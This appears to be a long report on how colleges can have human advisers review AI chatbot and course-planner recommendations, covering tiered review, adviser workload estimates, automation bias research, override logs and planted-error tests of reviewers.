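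Now suppose the chatbot gives the deadline and then asks whether anything is making the term difficult. Fifty students say yes, including eight of the 20, and an adviser calls all 50. The calls take 12.5 hours, or about an hour and a half for each student found. The adviser finds eight students instead of ten, but more than 230 hours are left for other work, including looking for students who never asked a question.

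The result depends on how many students answer the chatbot, and response rates vary widely. Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, studied a chatbot that texts students at California State University, Northridge. On average, about 5% of recipients replied to messages that invited a response, but nearly 46% replied to one that asked how they were doing before the spring semester. A college with a 5% response rate can't assume that the students who didn't reply are fine.

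#### Errors that a selective rule misses

Tiered review can also send a wrong recommendation straight to the student. Discussing every recommendation avoids this, but advisers may be less attentive in each conversation. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 19 of every 20 discussions will be about correct ones, and an adviser who rarely finds an error may stop looking.

Tiered review therefore catches more errors when:

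share of errors sent to advisers × catch rate under tiered review > catch rate under universal discussion

If a tiered review rule sends 80% of the errors to advisers, and they catch 60% of those they see, they catch 48% of all errors. Discussing every recommendation is better if it lowers their catch rate only to 55%, but worse if it lowers the rate to 40%. Nobody seems to have measured how much attention fades in advising, so a college can't settle the choice by reasoning alone. Neither rule helps students for whom the software produces no recommendation.

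### What the discussions would cost

Suppose an adviser has 300 students, each student receives four automated recommendations a term, and each discussion takes 15 minutes. Discussing all 1,200 recommendations would take 300 hours, or 53% of the 562.5 working hours in a 15-week term at 37.5 hours a week.

| Students per adviser | What the adviser discusses | Hours per term | Share of working time |
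|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | All four recommendations, separately | 300 | 53% |
| 600 | All four recommendations, separately | 600 | 107% |
| 300 | 60% of the recommendations | 180 | 32% |
| 300 | All four in one 30-minute meeting | 150 | 27% |

A caseload of 300 is close to the American average. *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success* (Newkirk-Kotfila, 2026) gives averages of 286 students per adviser at public four-year institutions and 319 at public two-year colleges. These figures come from the 2025 edition of a national survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners. EdNC's *The state of advising at NC community colleges* reports a lower average of 258 from its own survey of 22 North Carolina colleges in late 2025. With 258 students, discussing every recommendation would still take 46% of the term. A caseload of 600 is also plausible, since Georgia State had 700 students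 per adviser before it cut its caseloads.

Caseloads are more likely to rise than fall. Tyton Partners' *Driving Toward a Degree* (2021) put the average community-college caseload at 292 students, and it has grown by 27 in the four years since. According to Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), staff shortages are pushing more than 70% of large and public institutions to give each adviser more students. Nearly 40% of public four-year institutions also expect cuts to student support budgets within three years.

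The calculation leaves out preparation, notes and missed appointments. It also spreads the work evenly over the term, but course suggestions usually arrive together before registration. If all 300 students needed one 15-minute discussion in the two weeks before registration opened, the discussions would take 75 hours, every working hour in those two weeks. Students with urgent problems would have to wait, as would students whose suggested courses were good but might fill up in the meantime.

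Shorter discussions would take less time but also be less useful. At five minutes each, they would take 100 hours, or 18% of the term, but five minutes is hardly enough to check a prerequisite and ask about a student's job. Newkirk-Kotfila, who works on advising at NASPA, an association for student affairs staff, writes that even 15-minute meetings months apart make it hard to build a real connection with students. A single half-hour meeting about all four recommendations seems a better choice, because it takes half as long as four full-length discussions and gives the student time to raise other subjects. This would be closer to Old Dominion's existing advising block than to a requirement to discuss each recommendation separately.

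The 32% in the table assumes that 40% of recommendations need no discussion, a figure with only limited support in research. *Enhancing Academic Advising with AI Chatbots* (Shah, Yarger and Gamrat, 2025) presents early results from a chatbot called Nittany Advisor. According to Jiang and colleagues, 40% of frequently asked advising questions in that work were classified as requests for information that the institution's own sources can answer. That is a share of common questions, not of all the recommendations that software makes. A college whose software mostly answers questions about deadlines could exempt far more than 40% from discussion, while one that uses it mainly for degree plans might exempt almost none.

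### Eight advisers who checked every draft

Jiang and colleagues' trial of AdvisorX (called AdvisingWise in an earlier version of the paper) is the most direct test of what advisers think about reviewing everything. The system sends each draft answer to an adviser before the student sees it, along with a one-line summary, a list of sources and a note about anything it couldn't find. Four staff advisers and four academics took part, all of whom advised in the computer science department of a private American university.

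In interviews of about an hour, each adviser used AdvisorX to answer the same four student questions. The researchers chose questions that differed in how much information the system had. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advisers rated each draft's accuracy and tone, and then their willingness to let the system handle the question. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the advisers disagreed.

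| Type of question | What the system could use | Willingness to delegate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A document that answered the question | 4.12 | 0.64 |
| No answer | No relevant document | 3.88 | 0.83 |
| Student-specific | Facts about the student, such as courses taken | 3.62 | 1.51 |
| Indirect answer | Related documents that needed interpretation | 2.88 | 1.36 |

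The direct answer also scored highest for accuracy, and the other drafts' ratings were lower and more varied. Advisers were reluctant to delegate the last question, from the student who might fail a course, but accuracy doesn't explain this because most of them judged that draft accurate. Half of the eight advisers found its tone inadequate, and one wanted it to convey more urgency.

One adviser suggested that if an answer needs several bullet points, the student should be talking to an adviser. Software can easily detect a long answer with many conditions, so a college could use this as one of its sorting rules, although it would miss a student in trouble who received a short answer.

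The ratings are weak evidence about types of question because each type had only one example. The question that needed interpretation was also the only one about possible failure, so its low score could reflect the missing document, the seriousness of the situation or both. Advisers might have been happy to delegate a question that needed interpretation if it had concerned an obscure rule on library fines. The fairly high score for the question with no answer makes sense because the system responded that it lacked the information, and the advisers felt safer delegating to a system that did so.

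The advisers disagreed about whether checking every draft would save them work. One said that if every response needs verification, "it didn't help me at all". Another had said before trying the system that even 99% accuracy would leave it useless because of the other 1%. Yet after trying it, five of the eight advisers rated AdvisorX 4 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other three rated it 3. The study didn't measure how long advisers took to check a draft or compare that with writing an answer from scratch, so it can't show whether checking drafts saves work.

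Jiang and colleagues conclude that their system, which sends everything to an adviser, may not be the best use of advisers' attention. They suggest that software should answer routine requests for information without review and leave advisers the cases they want to be involved in. This is sensible, but advisers' willingness to delegate shouldn't be the only test. Advisers may be glad to delegate a tedious financial aid question that is easy to get wrong. The researchers also did not ask any students what they would have preferred.

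### Two universities where software answers first

The University of Hawaiʻi has used this kind of routing on a large scale. Its chatbots, from the company EdSights, answer students' questions and send them regular check-in messages. The contract costs $1.8 million over five years for ten campuses, according to the university's *Friendly AI chatbots support students* (2025).

*UH AI chatbots transforming student support* (University of Hawaiʻi, 2026) reports that students sent the university's chatbots 72,089 texts between 1 August and 10 December 2025. The chatbots answered 4,294 questions without staff, directed students to university services 5,554 times, and flagged 2,533 students for staff to contact. They also identified 1,905 students who felt nervous or overwhelmed. These figures come from the university and its vendor, and they don't include how many answers were wrong or how many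 students in trouble the chatbots failed to flag.

The university estimates that the chatbots saved staff about 357 hours. This is almost exactly five minutes for each of the 4,294 questions, so the university seems to have assumed a time per question rather than measured it. The spring figures fit the same assumption. The estimate also doesn't subtract the time that staff spent on the students whom the chatbots flagged. If each of the 2,533 follow-ups took 15 minutes, they would have needed 633 hours, far more than the estimated saving. The chatbots would save staff time overall only if the average follow-up took less than about eight and a half minutes.

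Even then, the chatbots could have been worthwhile, because the follow-ups may well have been a better use of staff time than repeatedly answering the same question about parking. But a college that introduces tiered review should expect staff to spend their time on different tasks, and it may still need as many advisers.

There is stronger evidence that software can handle deadlines from Northridge, where Mata and colleagues ran a randomised trial. They followed 8,708 students who started in 2018 and 2019, about half of whom received texts from the chatbot. When a student asks a question, the software looks for a match in a library of approved answers. If it rates the match as reliable, it replies immediately. Otherwise a member of staff writes an answer and adds it to the library.

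In the 2018–19 academic year, the chatbot reminded students who had not yet registered for classes to do so. By 16 August, those students were 34 percentage points more likely to have registered than similar students in the control group. By 15 September, the gap was only two points, so the reminder mostly made students register earlier. Over four years, the chatbot had no detectable effect on grades, credits, persistence or graduation.

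The trial supports letting software handle simple administrative tasks without a discussion. It doesn't show that an adviser would have done worse, because no group of students talked to an adviser instead. Northridge's software also sends only approved answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model can safely write its own.

Sorting also proved difficult in practice at Northridge. In the first year, 36% of the messages went only to students who needed them, but four years later the share had fallen to 6%. The chatbot team attributed the drop partly to students' changing needs, but sorting also relied on records that several offices had to keep sharing. A tiered rule has the same weakness, since software needs access to aid records to identify withdrawals that affect a student's aid and send them to an adviser.

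### What students want and what they do while they wait

Student surveys are more consistent with tiered review than with requiring advisers to discuss every recommendation. WGU Labs, the research arm of Western Governors University, a large online university in the United States, asked more than 4,500 of the university's students about AI support. *Students Are Open to AI-Powered Support in Some Contexts* reports that 81% were open to AI for general questions and 54% for tracking their progress, but only 14% for emotional support or motivation. For complex academic planning, 75% preferred a human mentor.

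A smaller survey of 545 students in September 2025 had a similar result. WGU Labs' *Trust, Technology, and the Human Touch* reports that 76% preferred help from a person when something was complex, and 8% disagreed. These students were 36 years old on average and had chosen to study online, so they may be more independent than an 18-year-old on a campus. But UCAS, which handles applications to British universities, found a similar pattern among applicants, who were comfortable using AI early in their search and much less so when making their final choices.

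None of these surveys asked students whether they wanted to discuss every recommendation with an adviser. A student who wants a person's help with complex planning might still resent a compulsory meeting about a library deadline. Preferences can also reflect what students are used to. Among the WGU students, 17% of those who were the first in their family to attend college were open to AI for emotional support, compared with 8% of the others. WGU Labs suggests that some students turn to AI because they have less human support.

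A college that sends students to the chatbot because they seem happy to use it may give the least human help to those who already have the least. UPCEA's *AI Augments, Never Replaces* warns of a two-tier system in which privileged students see advisers and the rest talk to machines. It recommends checking by income, family background and type of programme which students get the chatbot and which get an appointment. The risk is smaller if the college decides who sees an adviser by the kind of recommendation and applies the same rule to everyone, but it remains because some groups may ask more of the questions that the rule leaves to software.

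The same article warns that colleges may use the time saved to give each adviser more students. In the workload example, exempting 40% of recommendations reduced discussion time from 300 hours to 180. If the college then raised the caseload from 300 students to 500, discussions would take 300 hours again, and each student would have fewer of them than before the exemption.

#### Chatbots that no adviser reviews

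A rule that advisers discuss every recommendation with the student covers only the college's own software. A student who has to wait three days for an adviser can get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI in some way, and about 15% used it for companionship, advice or help with loneliness.

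Greenwood (2026), who manages the advice service at Lancaster University Students' Union, argues in *The biggest risk to SU advice services is ignoring AI* that heavy caseloads could delay help and push students towards AI. The article cites a Citizens Advice report of a person whom AI had advised not to respond to a court summons. In the smaller WGU survey, a third of students said they often turned to chatbots instead of staff, as did 63% of regular AI users.

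Some of this advice is wrong, and advisers often never learn about it. In the Arkansas State University poll, 41% of the students had followed incorrect AI advice, and two-thirds of those students said that no adviser had corrected it. For most, the mistake only wasted time, but 7% of those affected (about twelve students) missed a deadline and 6% (about ten) enrolled in the wrong class. The exact percentages mean little because these numbers are small and the poll was unscientific and excluded anyone who doesn't use AI. Still, requiring a discussion can do harm if students, while they wait for it, rely on advice that nobody at the college has checked.

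Delay is probably not the only reason students use these tools, so faster answers won't bring all of them back. A college can let its own chatbot answer simple questions immediately, and have advisers ask in every meeting whether the student has already had advice from AI. Asking takes a few seconds and may uncover a mistake that no review of the college's own software would find.

### Four situations under three rules

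The best rule depends on what happens if the recommendation is wrong and whether the student would notice. The table compares discussing every recommendation with tiered review and review on request.

| Situation | Discuss everything | Tiered review | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers a deadline question | The student waits for an answer that is usually right | The answer goes out at once, with its source | The answer goes out at once, and the student can query it |
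| Software suggests a new major | An adviser asks about the student's goals | An adviser asks about goals before the change takes effect | A student who trusts the suggestion may never ask |
| Chatbot explains how to withdraw from a course, which would reduce the student's aid | An adviser can check the aid, if a meeting is free before the deadline | An adviser or the aid office checks before the withdrawal takes effect | The student may not know that the aid is at stake |
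| A message suggests distress | The student may wait in the same queue as everyone else | Trained staff contact the student quickly, if the system detects the distress | The student may never ask |

A rough calculation shows why the college should require advisers to discuss the withdrawal with the student but not the deadline question. Suppose a discussion takes 15 minutes of an adviser's time, which costs the college $10. If discussing a deadline saves one student in 200 from a $100 late fee, the average benefit is 50 cents. If discussing a withdrawal saves one student in 20 from losing $1,500 in aid, the average benefit is $75.

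The hidden problems could change this result. If one deadline discussion in 200 also led the college to solve a problem, saving the student $1,900, the average benefit would rise to $10 and cover the cost of the discussion. A college that believes such problems are common should first try the cheaper follow-up question, because that may identify most of the same students.

For a change of major, the calculation is less useful, since nobody can measure the value of becoming an engineer. A discussion is still worthwhile because the decision depends on goals that the software can't weigh for the student. An adviser doesn't need to discuss every suggested major, though, since students may browse ten of them just because they enjoy it. It makes more sense to require one discussion when the student applies to change.

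A withdrawal needs a review that is both quick and careful. If the deadline is Friday and the next appointment is Monday, a rule that requires a discussion first could leave the student with a failing grade. The college should let the student submit the request by the deadline, then have someone check its effect on financial aid before it becomes final.

The conversation matters more than the recommendation only when a student is in distress. If the student needs someone to call them today, it hardly matters whether a chatbot gave the correct counselling hours. Requiring advisers to discuss every recommendation would guarantee a conversation eventually, but it would also fill their calendars with meetings about deadlines. Tiered review can put this student first, but only if the system recognises the distress. The college should set its filter to send staff too many messages rather than too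 few, since an unnecessary call takes only minutes. It also needs staff who are available to respond, because a message that sits unread from Friday evening until Monday is no better than one the filter missed.

#### Facts that would favour each rule

Discussing every recommendation makes sense where caseloads are small and most recommendations matter. An adviser with 75 students could hold all four discussions with each in 75 hours, or 13% of the term. A programme for students who are close to being dismissed might well work this way. A college would also have more reason to require discussion if it found that conversations about apparently routine recommendations often changed them. In the trials of phone calls and messages, a single contact rarely improved attendance or results, so they don't provide another reason for the requirement.

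Tiered review suits a college that has an ordinary caseload and recommendations ranging from trivial to serious. Software must be able to detect reliably the features used for sorting, such as whether an action changes the student's aid, visa or graduation date. If the college can't obtain the records needed for this, or finds that many serious errors go straight to students, it should send more kinds of recommendation to advisers until it has fixed the sorting.

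Review on request is enough when students can see a mistake, can easily reverse it, and will ask for a review. Students often don't ask, even when they know whom to contact. In St. Olaf College's *Academic Advising Frequencies & Means Report* (2026), which covers private American colleges that focus on bachelor's degrees, 97% of 5,431 students said they knew how to reach an adviser. Yet in Tyton Partners' national survey, which covers different colleges, only 29% of students reported using academic advising. When Nottingham Trent University emailed students who had gone silent and offered them a call, only about 4% booked one.

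## How to run the review and test whether it works

After a college decides which recommendations go to an adviser, it still has to decide what the adviser does with them, and in what order. Advisers who read the software's recommendation first may never look for facts that contradict it. If they phone the student before reading the record, they may use the call to ask for information that is already there.

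Dana, an invented student, is in the second year of a nursing degree. In week 8 of a 15-week term, the college's course planner estimates her chance of passing anatomy at 35% and recommends that she withdraw. She has until the end of week 9 to decide.

### Sorting the recommendation by its consequences

Under the college's sorting rule, a recommendation goes to an adviser if a mistake would be hard to undo. Withdrawing from anatomy would leave Dana with fewer credits than her grant requires, and she needs the course before next term's hospital placement, so an adviser reviews the recommendation. A reminder about the laboratory's opening hours would go straight to her.

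Sorting cases helps because advisers have little time, and at least one regulator accepts different levels of review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for formal review where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter review where it is low. For decisions such as disciplinary action or the withdrawal of funds, it calls for more than one person to judge the case independently. A college could use a second adviser only for dismissals and lost scholarships, since doing so for every course withdrawal would double the work.

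### The adviser's first view

The planner keeps its recommendation hidden while the adviser reads Dana's record and writes one line: "Probably stay. Good marks in two earlier biology courses, poor quizzes this term, cause unknown." The adviser then opens the recommendation.

Recording a first view lets the college see what advisers do when they disagree with the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If advisers never record a first view, the college has this problem with every recommendation that advisers accept.

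It is much less clear that recording a view before seeing the advice leads to better decisions. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so sticking to a first view meant rejecting some good advice as well as some bad advice.

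*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors scored before any help from the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better (p = 0.026), which counts against making people answer first.

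Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after participants saw incorrect AI feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. People who are unsure may be especially easy to sway. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. A new adviser could therefore abandon a correct first view just because the planner disagrees.

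*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research on measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the advice. In one-off decisions, these measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, a task closer to an adviser's work on risk flags.

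On balance, recording a first view is worthwhile for consequential recommendations, mainly because the college needs the record. Sticking to that view does little harm when the adviser can look up the rule. It is more dangerous with a prediction, because the software often forecasts better than the adviser. The adviser should therefore note facts that might matter, as in the line about Dana, but not their own percentage estimate.

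The extra time seems small. Fogliato's radiologists took about as long either way, and the doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, which could be chance. Irritation may be the bigger problem. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the measures that best reduced over-reliance often frustrated people. That is a good reason not to use this step for minor questions, such as those about library fines.

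If the software is a language model, the adviser should also keep their own first view out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had those answers, compared with 3% when it didn't. If an adviser types "I think Dana should stay", the model may repeat that view, and the adviser could mistake it for a second opinion.

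### Sources, dates and gaps

Dana's adviser sees beside the 35% that the planner used quiz marks up to week 5, attendance up to week 7 and grades from earlier terms. The screen also lists missing data, including the mid-term exam mark and any information about paid work. It links to the current withdrawal rule and the grant terms, much as AdvisorX lists its sources beside each draft.

A resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of privacy regulators, states that an overseer needs access to all the information relevant to the decision. In Dana's case, the list of gaps is the most useful thing on the screen. She took the mid-term exam in week 7, and the lecturer confirms that she scored 68%. When the adviser adds the mark and runs the prediction again, her estimated chance of passing rises to 52%.

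An explanation of the score might have been less helpful. Suppose the planner had added, "Students with low quiz marks and falling attendance often fail this course." This is true and sounds convincing, but it gives the adviser no hint that an exam mark is missing.

Research conflicts on whether explanations reduce automation bias. There is evidence, such as Green's, that they can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. These results are consistent if the benefit depends on how easily a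 person can check the advice. A link to the paragraph about withdrawals makes checking quick, whereas a fluent account of why the planner flagged Dana gives the adviser nothing to check.

Some of the laboratory evidence may exaggerate automation bias among advisers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine that found it used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Advisers do have a stake, but an adviser with forty cases to clear by Friday may not behave much like a careful expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

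The same report suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A useful line for Dana's adviser might be, "Last year, 37 of 100 students with a score like this passed." In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see the AI's confidence were better at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Questions that prompted reflection were less effective, since people still tended to follow wrong advice.

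### Time and authority to disagree

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test of whether a college has enough reviewers. If V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time that one careful review takes, and C the reviewer time available, then real review is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

Suppose the planner produces 150 withdrawal recommendations in the two weeks before the deadline, and each takes 20 minutes to review. That is 50 hours of work, but three advisers who can each spare ten hours have only 30. Cutting each review to 12 minutes would fit the work into that time, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes more lenient and less reliable when time is short. The college would do better to borrow advisers from another office, run the planner two weeks earlier, or limit the review to students whose money or progression is at stake.

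The EDPS recommends limiting reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other tasks during review. Most advisers can't realistically put aside their other work for a whole day, but a college could reserve two hours each morning for review, with no appointments or phone calls.

Advisers also need to be able to disagree with the system without getting into trouble. The EDPS checklist calls for a job description that states reviewers may override the system, and for reviewers to be able to halt it without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. The ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from the British regulator, adds that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like human control. Dana's adviser would be in that position if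 a manager with a target for withdrawals had to approve every change.

### What the record lacks and what the student wants

The adviser phones Dana, tells her what the planner recommended, and asks whether anything has affected her this term that her marks wouldn't show. Dana says she worked nights at a care home and missed several quizzes, but gave up the job in week 6.

This is the kind of outside information that can justify an override. But Dana took the exam after she left the job, so her mark of 68% already reflects some of the benefit. The adviser therefore raises the estimate only slightly, to about 55%. An adviser who first heard about the job and then added the exam mark could easily have counted the same improvement twice.

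At 55%, the choice is close, and it depends on things that only Dana can weigh. The adviser explains that if she withdraws, she will lose part of her grant and wait a year for the placement. If she stays and fails, the placement will also be delayed, and she will have a failing grade on her record. She could also stay and have weekly tutoring. The adviser describes the odds as "a bit better than even for students with marks like yours", which is easier to understand than a risk score and isn't a prediction of what Dana herself will do.

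Dana decides to stay and take the tutoring. The adviser records her choice, the consequences they discussed and the date, then reads the note back to her. If she had chosen to withdraw because a parent was ill, the adviser would have recorded that as her reason, even though the planner had also recommended withdrawing.

### Logging the override and fixing its cause

The log records the planner's recommendation, the adviser's first view, the final decision and the reason for any override. Dana's entry gives two reasons, a missing exam mark and outside information about her working hours. It doesn't need the name of the care home or anything about her health. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides, the reasons for them and the considerations behind each final decision.

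The log is much easier to use when advisers pick from a short list of reasons for overriding the software. Five reasons would cover most cases in student services: the record was wrong or late, the software misapplied a rule, the adviser had outside information, the recommended help didn't fit the problem, or the student preferred another option. With free text alone, someone would have to read hundreds of notes, and a list of thirty reasons would tempt advisers to choose the first one.

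At the end of the month, the coordinator finds that 14 of 40 overrides of withdrawal advice had the same cause as Dana's. The planner was running before lecturers' exam marks reached it. The college can load the marks every night, or stop the planner from recommending withdrawal until it has the student's exam mark. The college should then run the planner again for every student who received the old advice, because some of their advisers will have accepted it.

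The EDPS asks organisations to look for the underlying cause of a failure rather than make a scapegoat of the reviewer. Like Green, it says that if a system needs frequent intervention, organisations should fix it before relying on it. A college might decide in advance, for example, to suspend automated withdrawal advice if advisers correct more than one in ten recommendations for factual errors. Overrides for student preference shouldn't count towards this limit.

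Advisers need a way to report faults without waiting for the monthly count. Virginia Tech names a member of staff to whom they can report worrying AI outputs. The ICO's guide warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors into later automated decisions, so someone should check a sample of overrides before the college feeds them back into the software. The college should also review the procedure after every software update, since advisers may have learned to watch for a fault that no longer exists.

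### Signs of review in name only

A college could follow all these steps on paper and still have advisers who approve everything. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with tests of whether reviewers detect and correct errors. A checklist is cheap, but it may confirm that a reviewer had training and an override button without showing that the reviewer catches errors. Testing gives better evidence but takes much more money and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running tests where the checklist gives no clear answer.

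The review log is a good place to start because the college already has it. An adviser who approves an eight-term degree plan four seconds after opening it has almost certainly not compared it with the catalogue. The ICO, the British regulator, calls this kind of approval a "rubber stamp" on its page *Meaningful human involvement*. Warning signs like this can have innocent explanations, so the college should check before it accuses anyone.

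| Sign in the log | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | The adviser read the plan earlier, in a meeting | Whether the adviser opened the plan and its sources before |
| No overrides in a term | The adviser had only simple cases | Whether the adviser catches planted errors |
| First views that always match the software | The right answer was obvious | Whether the adviser could see the recommendation early |
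| The same reason pasted into every override | One fault affected many students | The records of a few of those students |
| Managers reverse most overrides | Advisers have misunderstood a rule | Who was right in a sample of cases |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software security, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. It also argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, whatever the official process is. This seems right over hundreds of cases, but an adviser who reviews only twenty cases with a 5% error rate has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

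### Why the override rate says little

In a hypothetical example, two teams each review 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. As before, an override either corrects a wrong recommendation or makes a right one wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 30 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 4% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
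| False override rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 160 |

With no review, the college would have had 100 errors. Team A misses 40 errors and adds 20, which leaves 60. Team B leaves 160, but it overrides more often, so a manager who looks only at the override rate might praise it for being vigilant.

Teams with the same override rate can perform very differently. A third team that overrode 20 wrong and 60 right recommendations would have the same 4% rate as Team A and would leave 140 errors.

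*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. A college therefore needs both the catch rate and the false override rate. It can't calculate either from the log alone, because the log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong.

### Planted errors

A college can measure the catch rate by deliberately adding errors to the software's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular exercises of this kind and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. A reviewer passes by rejecting the altered advice, and may be relying on the software too much if they accept it.

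*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to build such a test. The tester works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. For a degree plan, this might mean moving a course ahead of its prerequisite. If there were two changes, nobody could be sure which one the adviser had noticed. The tester also records what the adviser could look up and how long the review took.

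#### How many errors the college needs

Suppose the true catch rate is about 60%, and the college wants to estimate it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of planted errors is:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

With 30 planted errors, the margin would be about 17 points either way, so a result of 60% would hardly distinguish a good team from a mediocre one. Narrowing the margin to five points would require about 369 planted errors. At 15 minutes each, 92 reviews would take advisers 23 hours. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the true margin will be wider if three advisers handle all 92 cases.

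These figures are for a team. The best evidence on measuring individuals comes from airports, where software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 security officers over four years. They needed about 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per officer, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

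The airport planted items in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an adviser would have to review nearly 3,500 recommendations to see 100 planted errors, which could take years. A college should therefore use the results to judge the team and the procedure, not to rank or discipline individual advisers.

#### Making the errors realistic

Airport security officers who found more planted X-ray images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through security. But the test can lose its value if reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 planted images, and about a third showed visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A planted course plan would have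 the same problem if it included an obviously fake course, such as "Test 101".

The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the software has made. They should include omissions, which may be especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases of information missing from a paper. The study tested AI reviewers rather than people, but an adviser could just as easily overlook a requirement missing from the software's advice.

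Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. *The message matters* cites a large body of research showing that people miss rare targets disproportionately often. If planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 4%, advisers may become more alert and catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work. This helps students while the planting continues, but the college shouldn't assume that the higher catch rate will last after it stops.

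#### Keeping planted errors away from students

The safest test uses a fictional student. A coordinator models the student's record on an old case, leaves out any real person's name, number or contact details, and puts it in the ordinary queue. The system blocks every message, registration and change to a live record that the case would trigger. As soon as the adviser decides, the screen shows that the case was a test and gives the right answer. The coordinator checks each evening that no test case remains open, and keeps all test cases out of the college's statistics and the software's training data.

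Planting errors in drafts to real students requires more care. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and inserts a small error in about one in a thousand. The system prevents the doctor from sending anything during the exercise, and the doctor can suspend the exercises when a message is urgent. A college would also have to restore the original draft afterwards and have the adviser review it again. Similarly, when an airport officer reports a planted item, the software removes it and the officer inspects the real bag again.

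The EDPS supports planted anomalies only where the test can't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' work. This rules out planting errors in messages that suggest distress, or in withdrawal cases on the day of the deadline, because even a short delay could hurt the student. For most colleges, test cases about invented students will be simpler and safer than altered drafts.

Like airport officers, advisers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Hunter and colleagues warn that the exercises could damage morale or teach people to reject good advice, and they recommend a debriefing after each one. They also outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether the exercises reduce over-reliance or just replace it with too much suspicion. In the meantime, a college can include test cases with no error and count how many its advisers override.

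An invented record can test whether advisers check the rules, but not whether they ask good questions, because there is no student to call. To test their questioning, a colleague can play a student who has a night job and mentions it only if the adviser asks.

### Blind second review

Planted errors are of little use where no written rule gives the right answer, as with many risk flags. Instead, a second adviser can review a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first adviser's decision. If the two disagree, a third person looks at the reasons and the evidence.

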